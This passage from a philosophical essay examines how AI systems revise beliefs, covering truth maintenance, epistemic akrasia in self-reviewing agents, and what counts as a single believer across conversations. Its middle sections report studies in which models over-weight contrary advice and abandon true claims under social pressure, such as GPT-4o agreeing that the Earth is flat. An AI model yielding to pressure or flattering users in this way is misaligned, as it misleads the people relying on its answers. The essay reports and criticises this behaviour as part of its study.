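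Harman and Gärdenfors object that people don't work like this. Experiments have found that people seldom remember why they believe something, and often go on believing it after the original evidence has been discredited. Harman thinks they are entitled to go on believing whatever they have no special reason to doubt. This is plausible for the date, since someone who has forgotten where they learned that Monday is a public holiday needn't stop believing it. Doyle replies that the program can allow for this by giving each belief an extra reason to accept it, which holds unless someone has directly challenged the belief.

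Gärdenfors also thinks that keeping track of reasons takes more resources than it is worth. Doyle answers that when there are no assumptions, update time grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs. With assumptions it can grow exponentially, but Gärdenfors's entrenchment ranking is at least as demanding if it is to carry the same information. Recording reasons therefore seems sensible for a machine, even if people manage without it.

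### When an agent doubts its own conclusion

Many artificial agents now review their own work. A review may find that a conclusion is unjustified without showing that it is false. Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that the agent need not always drop such a conclusion.

In the main example, an agent examines computer code and reasons, correctly, that an attacker could exploit it. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but doesn't point to any mistake. The warning is misleading, but the agent can't know that. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, yet the agent still believes the code is unsafe. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that the belief is unjustified.

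A wide-scope norm forbids holding both attitudes but leaves open which one the agent should give up. Some philosophers think it should give up the conclusion. Otherwise, it could dismiss any warning by arguing that the code is unsafe and the warning must therefore be wrong. That argument relies on the reasoning that the warning calls into question. Michael Titelbaum thinks that when a warning is misleading, the agent should instead give up its judgement about itself. Others think it can be reasonable to hold both attitudes at once.

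Agolli also takes a practical defence of deferring to the self-assessment from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. Lasonen-Aarnio allows that a belief can remain justified despite a misleading warning, but still criticises people who hold on to it. To keep only the right beliefs, they would have to be sensitive to mistakes they failed to notice, and people normally can't be. They can only ignore all such warnings or give in to them all, and giving in works better when warnings are usually right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 warnings are accurate, and that keeping a soundly reasoned conclusion earns a point while keeping a defective one loses a point. Someone who ignores every warning then scores $100-900=-800$, while someone who always gives in scores zero.

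Agolli accepts this for an agent that can't tell the cases apart, but thinks that an artificial agent might be able to. Something inside it, such as its level of confidence, might influence which conclusions it keeps without being available to its self-assessment. In a constructed example, this signal is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 45 of the 900 defective ones. An agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present scores $95-45=50$. The self-assessment has a different clue to go on, such as a quick check of one step in the reasoning. The 1,000 cases then divide like this:

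| What the agent does | What its self-assessment concludes | Sound | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the conclusion | justified | 38 | 1 |
| Keeps the conclusion | unjustified | 57 | 44 |
| Drops the conclusion | justified | 2 | 19 |
| Drops the conclusion | unjustified | 3 | 836 |

The agent keeps 101 conclusions against its own assessment, 57 sound and 44 defective. Dropping them all would lower its score from 50 to 37. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but wrong in most of the 101 where it would overrule the agent. Agolli made these figures up to show that this could happen.

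The doubts are still useful in this example. Suppose the agent can check a conclusion before reporting it, that each check deducts 0.2 points, and that checking catches every defective conclusion. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked scores $57-44=13$ points, while checking them all scores $57-20.2=36.8$. For the 39 undisputed ones, checking would lower the score from 37 to 30.2. The agent therefore scores best by keeping all 140 conclusions and checking only the disputed ones. Agolli concludes that an adverse self-assessment is a reason to look again. A designer should let such an assessment force a withdrawal only if there is evidence that doing so improves results on the conclusions the agent would otherwise keep.

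The result depends on the assumption that a defective conclusion is exactly as bad as a sound one is good. If it is more than about 1.3 times as bad, dropping all 101 scores better than keeping them. The argument from truth to consistency also works only if error is worse than truth is good, so people who accept that argument may have reason to side with the self-assessment here. Agolli acknowledges the equal weighting and concedes that a 56% chance of being sound may not be enough for outright belief. An agent that instead treated the disputed conclusions as hypotheses to check would no longer be akratic.

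This objection doesn't defeat the more general point that a conflict alone doesn't show what should give way. In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in this ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment correctly flags the error, but the agent keeps the conclusion. It should drop the conclusion, yet its conflict looks just like that of the agent with the unsafe code. Rewarding an agent for agreeing with itself wouldn't help, since it could earn the reward by approving whatever it already thinks.

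We don't know whether any existing system is like the one in the example. Agolli cites a study in which a probe of a model's internal activity separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than the model did when asked. The probe scored 0.85 and the model 0.74, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. But a right answer can come from bad reasoning, and nobody has yet measured whether a model has a signal for good reasoning that it can't use when assessing itself.

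### Giving too much weight to contrary advice

Confidence is one candidate for such a signal. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's confidence affects whether it changes its mind. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, which of two figures was a city's latitude, and worked out its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, had answered the same question. This adviser was fictional, and its answer agreed with Gemma's, disagreed, or was blanked out. In half of the 36 conditions Gemma could see its own first answer, and in the rest the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Each condition used 2,000 questions.

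For a question with two possible answers, there is a simple rule for when to switch. Let $p$ be one's confidence in one's own answer and $a$ the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees. If the adviser's mistakes are independent of one's own, the odds that one was right become

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-a}{a}$$

These odds are less than even exactly when $p<a$, so one should switch when the adviser is more reliable than one is confident. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched much more readily than that:

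| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switching is right if confidence is below | Gemma switched more often than not if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right half the time on such questions is no better than a coin flip, so their advice shouldn't change anyone's mind. Across all levels of accuracy, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. The true excess may be larger, because the researchers had told Gemma that the adviser had learned from the same data. The two would probably share some mistakes, so the advice should have counted for less.

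Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect on Gemma. Faced with contrary advice, it switched 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% when that answer was visible. It wasn't just copying the visible answer, because when Kumaran and colleagues replaced its first answer with a wrong one in an easier task, it corrected the answer 74.5% of the time. Gemma stuck to an answer only if it appeared to be its own. When they told it that the visible answer came from a different model, it switched about as often as when the answer was hidden.

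Olsson asked whether taking on a commitment affects what a believer goes on to believe. In this experiment, apparently having given an answer did affect Gemma, but not rationally, since an earlier answer is no evidence about a city's latitude. Neither Levi nor Brandom thinks that people should stick to a claim just because they have made it. GPT-4o, a larger model, also stuck to answers it could see and gave contrary advice too much weight. Both models now have much stronger successors.

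### Updating on premises and data

Other experiments give a model new information about the question itself. In an early one, Belief-R, described in *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) told about 30 models that if a student has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has one. It follows that she will study late. They then added that if the library stays open, she will study late. With this premise added, most people say that she may or may not, since the library might close. If the added premise is instead that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, most people keep the original conclusion.

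Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on questions where people change their answer and its accuracy on questions where they don't. The best models scored about 50%, which a model could also get by never changing its answer or by always saying "may or may not". Models that did well on one kind of question tended to do badly on the other, and asking them to reason step by step hardly helped.

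These results are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. Wilie and colleagues asked what necessarily follows from the premises, and in classical logic the first two premises still imply that she will study late, whatever premises are added. A model that kept this conclusion satisfied the closure norm but lost marks because the answer key used the majority answer of human annotators. The test measures whether a model shares people's sense that everyday conditionals have exceptions. A programmer using the truth maintenance system would enter those exceptions in the list $O$.

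*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports experiments in which most models gave a higher probability to the true answer as they saw more scientific findings. It measures each change in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. Going from a credence of 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the odds by nine, a change of about 9.5 decibans. A large change can be a proper response to strong evidence or an overreaction to weak evidence, so judging it requires comparing its size with the strength of the evidence.

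By that standard, models sometimes revise too much and sometimes too little. Gemma overreacted to contrary advice, but *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes a study in which models that looked up news reports tended to change their probabilities too little. It also describes work by Imran and colleagues, who tested models without instruction tuning from five families and found that larger ones came closer to Bayesian updating. The correlation between this closeness and the logarithm of model size was 0.906.

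How far someone should revise a belief also depends on how much evidence they already have. A person who has seen 5 heads in 10 coin tosses and a person who has seen 500 in 1,000 both expect heads about half the time. If the next 16 tosses include 12 heads, the overall share of heads rises to 65% for the first person but stays at about 50% for the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tests language models this way, adding 8, 16 or 32 new tosses to a record and asking for the next outcome. This test can distinguish states that would give the same answer to a single question about the coin.

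Even a perfect score would not settle whether a machine is obliged to revise its beliefs. According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), small networks can come close to ideal Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but this doesn't show that training updates their weights by Bayes' rule, let alone that the networks ought to follow it.

### Giving in without evidence

A model may also change its answer without being given any evidence. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to convince 16 models that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5. Eight of the models were available in October 2025, and the other eight were their successors in February 2026. In conversations of up to 20 turns, the researchers appealed to friendship, argued that a system trained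 on text can't really know anything, exploited the models' earlier concessions, and criticised the models' way of arguing, but they never offered evidence about the Earth, Spain or arithmetic.

Every model gave way at some point. The October models usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or partnership were enough. When a user asked GPT-4o to trust the user's judgement over its own, it agreed that the Earth is flat and described how the horizon looks from there. Some of the February models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals but gave way later, after conceding that their confidence was only a product of their training.

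The experiment shows that models can give up such claims, but not how often they do. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a claim as lost if the model gave it up even once. They counted suspending judgement about 2 + 2 = 4 the same as asserting that the answer is 5. They didn't try the same conversations on people. A model might also have been playing along, although the prompts asked for sincere agreement.

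The argument that worked on the newer models presents them with a conflict between three claims:

- I am justified in saying that 2 + 2 = 4.
- I can't check my own reasoning without relying on it.
- Nobody is justified in saying anything unless they can check their reasoning independently.

At least one of these has to be given up, and the models gave up the first. It would be much better to give up the last, because it would also stop people from asserting anything. Levi would never give up arithmetic, and on Gärdenfors's ranking it should be among the most entrenched beliefs. A model could also have admitted that it had no answer to the argument and kept its claim about arithmetic, much as Harman advises people to do with paradoxes. Sokol and colleagues report that no model did this when it gave way.

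Models have been observed to keep a position while they could rebut the arguments against it and to give it up when they no longer could. This is partly to their credit, since it means they responded to arguments. But being unable to rebut an argument isn't always a reason to accept its conclusion. Someone who can't find the mistake in a proof that 1 = 2 should still conclude that there is one.

Pressure and evidence are sometimes hard to separate. A librarian who keeps insisting that the library is open on Monday applies pressure but also gives evidence, because librarians know their opening hours, whereas a stranger's hurt feelings about Barcelona are not evidence about Spain. Sokol and colleagues suggest varying the tone of a conversation while keeping the argument the same. If the answer changes with the tone, the model is yielding to pressure.

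A model that yields to pressure may still be subject to rational norms. A juror who votes with the majority to avoid a quarrel, and talks himself into believing the verdict, has violated a norm that applies to him. It matters that he could have followed the evidence, and experiments can test whether a model could have done so. Suppose a chatbot changes its answer about Monday after reading a genuine notice, but in another conversation abandons correct arithmetic to agree with a user. It can respond to evidence, so if rational norms apply to it at all, abandoning the arithmetic was irrational. Calling a system irrational would make little sense if it responded only to tone.

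Philosophers would still disagree about the chatbot that gave up arithmetic. Levi would ask whether it treats this as a lapse once someone points it out. Brandom would say that a plea for friendship doesn't challenge a claim about sums, so the chatbot was entitled to keep its claim. On the view that belief aims at truth, it matters whether the developers rewarded the model for pleasing users, because if so, it did what it was trained to do. Schwitzgebel would be less inclined to say that it had a stable belief about arithmetic at all.

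Williams's test for whether a belief rests on evidence can also help show why a model changed its answer. If a chatbot now expects the library to be open because of the notice, it should change its answer back, as the truth maintenance system would, once the user points out that the notice is from last year. If it changed its answer because the user was upset, there is no evidence to withdraw. If asked why it now thinks the library is open, it could only cite the user's feelings, which have no bearing on the opening hours, or make up a reason.

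## Which part of an AI system would be the believer

Criticising a chatbot for changing its answer when a user pushes back assumes that whatever gave the second answer also gave the first. Within one conversation, this assumption seems safe. But suppose Ana asks a chatbot whether the library is open on Monday and it says yes, while Ben asks the same chatbot in a separate conversation and it says no. If Ana and Ben disagreed like this, one of them would be wrong, but neither would have contradictory beliefs. The chatbot has broken a consistency norm only if a single believer gave both answers.

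Chat windows encourage people to think that there is one believer. As *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out, the user sees one name and one column of text in the first person. The system behind these may include model weights, retrieved memories, databases, hidden instructions and calls to several models. "I" could refer to the model, the service, the character or the session.

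| Candidate | What it retains | What could contradict what | How it could revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | What the model learned in training | Answers in any two conversations | Only if developers retrain the model |
| One conversation | The training and the messages so far | Two answers in that conversation | By withdrawing an answer, until the conversation ends |
| The character the model plays | Its traits and opinions, wherever the model plays it | Any two statements in character | Within one conversation, with no effect on the others |
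| An agent with lasting memory | The training and whatever it has saved | Today's answer and last month's note | By correcting its notes |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers credits these systems with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs, and asks what has them. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), he looks for a single system that itself processes the messages and produces the replies, lasts through a conversation, and has reasonably coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. Congdon, in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), objects that this approach concentrates on mechanics and leaves out experience. The omission matters if only conscious things can believe, but neither Levi nor Brandom makes experience a condition of having commitments.

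### Weights, machines and conversations

Chalmers rejects the model itself as the believer, because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs.

The computers that run the model are also poor candidates for the believer. A company may process Ana's first message in New York, her second in Texas and her third in California, and one chip may handle her conversation and Ben's at the same time. If the believer were a piece of hardware, whether the chatbot had contradicted itself would depend on how the company assigned messages to machines.

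Chalmers prefers to treat the believer as a virtual entity, which exists wherever the conversation runs. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with Amazon's shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world and is still real. If the company switches models mid-conversation, Chalmers still counts the whole conversation as one subject, a "thread" in which each model takes over the context from the one before. On this view, Ana's thread and Ben's are two subjects, so their different answers don't violate any norm.

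Jonathan Birch denies that even one conversation has a lasting subject, because he thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that much more carries over. For each token, a model computes numbers that it uses in later steps. When Llama 3 70B, an older open model, processes its 101st token, it has 64,000 links to the earlier ones (8 in each of 80 layers for each of 100 tokens), and each link carries 128 numbers. Some of what carries over resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a state representing "rabbit" became active before the line began and steered the words towards that ending.

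A different model can't use these numbers. If the company switched models mid-line, the new model would read the transcript, form its own plan and might end the line on "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other, whereas Chalmers sees one subject.

This disagreement affects who has to revise. Suppose the first model tells Ana that the library closes on every public holiday, and its replacement tells her that the library will open on one. On Brandom's view, Ana could reasonably treat the thread as one speaker, since the second model has the record and can defend or withdraw what the first one said. If the obligation comes from belief's aim at truth, the second model has it only if it also believes what the first one said, and having the sentence in its transcript doesn't establish that it does.

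An experiment by Smolin and Wilder gives some support for treating conversations separately. They asked two models to reason about a case, such as how likely a player was to be the werewolf, without asking for a number. They collected five separate pieces of reasoning for each case, then had the model continue each one several times and state a probability. About half the variation in a case's probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model continued. The weights still mattered, since answers that followed one piece usually helped predict decisions that followed another. But for these cases the model seems to have settled on a definite view only while reasoning. Ana's and Ben's chatbots might therefore disagree because they happened to reason differently, as two people with the same evidence sometimes do.

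### The character

A chatbot can also contradict itself because someone has asked it to play a part. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe all of a chatbot's conversation as role play. On their account, the underlying model is a simulator with no beliefs of its own. It produces what a character would say, and that character can appear to have beliefs.

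They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object, say a teapot, and answers accordingly, but a chatbot can make up each answer to fit the ones before without picking anything. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. The chatbot could therefore answer consistently throughout the game without ever having a belief about what the object was.

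Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, and they note that letting the chatbot write the object down where the user can't see it is an easy remedy. Models that reason privately before they answer can do this. If such a model writes "teapot" and later says that the object is alive, its answer contradicts what it wrote.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for a difference between playing a character and believing what the character says. They had models play 15 characters, including Darwin, and used probes of the models' internal activity to score claims that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false. A score of 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the score of these claims by only 0.05, and the model defended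 them 14% of the time when challenged. A more thorough method, which trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on reflections in character, raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be measuring something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Still, the results fit the ordinary judgement about actors. A model that says the Sun goes round the Earth while playing Aristotle, and denies it afterwards, has not contradicted itself.

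The helpful assistant that answers Ana is also a character, but it can't disown what it says the way an actor can disown a line, because the actor has opinions of his own. If Shanahan and colleagues are right that the simulator has no beliefs, then nothing behind the assistant holds a different opinion about the library, and the assistant is the only thing that could believe what it says.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the assistant does have beliefs. They compare it with a character in a game of Dungeons and Dragons between two friends. Roberta plays a ruthless queen, and her friend can predict the queen's next move from the queen's desires. But he can predict it equally well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her ideas about the queen, so there is no need to count the queen as an extra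 mind. With a chatbot, they find no coherent player behind the character, so the best predictions come from crediting the character itself with beliefs. They locate the character in the conversation and think it can survive a change of model, just as several men in *The Princess Bride* are in turn the Dread Pirate Roberts. Their argument assumes, with Dennett, that something has beliefs if crediting it with them is the best way to predict its behaviour.

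Beckmann and Butlin consider the bolder possibility that every conversation where a model takes on the same stable character belongs to one mind. Ana and Ben would then have been talking to the same believer. If two users told it incompatible things about recent events, it would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin don't think this defeats the view, and compare it to a person believing different things at different times because of different experiences.

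The comparison is imperfect because a person who changes her mind has usually given up the earlier belief, or can notice the conflict. Ana's and Ben's conversations happen at the same time, and neither has access to the other. If the character in both conversations counts as one mind, it holds contradictory beliefs. But under Helton's version of "ought" implies "can", it has no obligation to reconcile them, because it has no way to do so.

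### Fragments of one mind

People also hold some beliefs without combining them. David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), describes three beliefs he once had about Princeton: Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the first two beliefs put the street and the railroad at least 50 degrees apart. As with the rule, the date and the notice, any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

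Lewis says his beliefs were in overlapping fragments that were active in different situations. One contained the belief about the street, another the belief about the railroad, and both contained the belief that the street and railroad were parallel. He never believed the conjunction of all three, because no fragment contained it. When he put the fragments together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and railroad both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

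Lewis is inclined to think that closure holds without restriction inside each fragment. It fails across fragments, because a conclusion that needs premises from two fragments may belong to neither. This explains how people can have inconsistent beliefs without believing everything. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* attributes a related view to Robert Stalnaker, who holds that people miss consequences of their beliefs partly because those beliefs belong to separate belief states.

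The explanation works less well when all the premises are in plain view. A chess player who overlooks a checkmate can see the whole board and knows the rules, so it is hard to say which fragments she has failed to combine. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds models of this kind promising but crudely simplified. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) presents a later version that requires less than full closure. In this version, only the obvious logical information becomes available, a batch at a time, as an agent's attention shifts.

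*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes an agent by listing what information it can use for each purpose. A phone book sorted by number contains the same listings as an ordinary one, but only the first lets someone quickly look up who has a given number. The paper's character Jack has a similar problem. Asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she lives in apartment 23-H, but asked who lives in 23-H, he can't think of her name. In much the same way, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son. Elga and Rayo's lists don't specify how a mind works inside, so they apply to a language model as easily as to Jack.

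None of this yet implies a duty to merge the fragments. Lewis describes keeping them apart as a way to avoid trouble, and checking all one's beliefs for conflicts would take far too long. The case for merging is stronger when a task needs both fragments. If a visitor had asked Lewis how to get from Nassau Street to the railroad, he could hardly have answered well without combining them. A duty to merge only in such cases would match the modest closure norm, which covers consequences that bear on the question at hand.

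Whether Ana's and Ben's conversations are fragments of one mind depends on why the answers differ. If Ben pasted in a notice about Monday and Ana didn't, Ana's chatbot has no access to the notice and never will. Lewis's fragments belonged to one person who could eventually bring them together. Nothing does that for these two transcripts, so in that case they are better described as belonging to separate subjects with different evidence.

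The answers might instead differ because Ana asked whether the library was open, Ben asked whether it was shut, and the model tends to agree. Ana's chatbot would then have given Ben's answer if she had used his wording. Both tendencies come from the weights, so every new conversation starts with both. The conflict is then inside each conversation, like the conflict among Lewis's beliefs before he noticed it, and Ana can reveal it by asking both questions. Once both answers are in the transcript, her chatbot can compare them and withdraw one.

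Two conflicting replies are only weak evidence that one agent holds both attitudes, as Agolli also argues. The evidence would be stronger if each attitude had its own effect on what the agent keeps doing. If an agent plans its Monday around the library being open while warning everyone who asks that the library will be shut, both attitudes are influencing the same agent's behavior.

Whether "the model" believes something also depends on which of two standards we use. Lewis counts a sentence as true according to a body of beliefs if it is true according to some fragment, but he accepts that one could instead require it to be true according to every fragment. If a model answers Ana and Ben differently, then by the first standard it believes both that the library is open on Monday and that it isn't, while by the second it has no belief either way. Someone who says that the model contradicts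 itself is assuming the first standard.

### An agent with lasting memory

An agent can link separate conversations by saving what it learns. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that longer life and persistent memory could narrow the gap between an agent playing a character that has needs and a self, and the agent really having them.

An agent with lasting memory has more to revise, in more places. Suppose an agent has saved the rule that the library closes on every public holiday. A program has since condensed the agent's notes into a summary that includes the line "never plan errands in town on public holidays". The agent has also set reminders to return books the day before each holiday, and its weights make it likely to assume that libraries close on such days. Then a notice arrives that contradicts the saved rule, and the agent corrects that rule.

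The correction changes nothing else. A search for "library" won't find the summary, because it doesn't mention the library. The reminders will go off as before. To revise properly, the agent needs a record of which notes depended on the rule, which is what Doyle's truth maintenance system keeps. If the program deleted the original notes after summarising them, the agent may be unable to determine whether the advice about errands was based on the library's hours or something else, such as the bus timetable. As with the farmers' market, a new note can override what is in the weights only when the agent retrieves it.

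An agent with a searchable memory works only with the records its search returns, never with everything at once, so its memory is fragmented in almost exactly Lewis's sense. Fragments may explain more about such an agent than they do about people. Critics complain that we posit fragments in someone's mind only because that person failed to put two things together, so the fragments explain nothing. With an agent, engineers can look up which records it retrieved on each occasion.

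The agent can also search its notes for conflicts, either before acting on them or overnight when it is idle. If Ana's and Ben's assistants saved "open on Monday" and "shut on Monday" in one shared memory, any later conversation that retrieved both records could resolve the contradiction. An agent that can do this has a far better claim to be a single believer than a character spread over conversations that share no memory.

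### Accepting responsibility for past claims

Another approach is to look at what a speaker does about its earlier claims. If Ana says that the library is open and Ben says that it is shut, neither has to withdraw anything. If Ana says both, she has to withdraw one, because she is responsible for both. One could infer that being a single believer is nothing more than accepting responsibility for a set of claims and therefore having to resolve any conflict between them. Brandom develops a similar idea from Kant. The approach suits artificial agents because it doesn't require a single body or even a single set of weights. If an agent read a note from last month, recognised a mistake in it as its own and told the people it had misled, it would be the same believer that made the mistake.

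Accepting responsibility for what they have said can't be what makes someone a single believer, because people could then escape a contradiction whenever it suited them by refusing responsibility. If a man makes a promise on Sunday, then on Monday denies it and shrugs off a recording of it, he is still the man who promised.

Chatbots also accept responsibility too easily. A chatbot may well apologise for another model's mistakes if it is given a transcript that labels them as its own. Gemma tended to stick to answers only when they appeared to be its own, which shows that a label can change how a model treats a claim without changing who made it.

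Accepting responsibility for a claim can settle who has to correct it without settling who believed it. This is true even if accepting responsibility takes more than an apology, and the agent must also correct whatever depended on the claim and keep doing so when nobody is watching. A new head librarian can do all this for her predecessor's announcements because she has taken over the job, without ever having believed them. If an agent has lasting memory, the one that has to make the correction will often be the one that held the belief, because the notes it has to correct are also the ones it will rely on the next time someone asks about the library.
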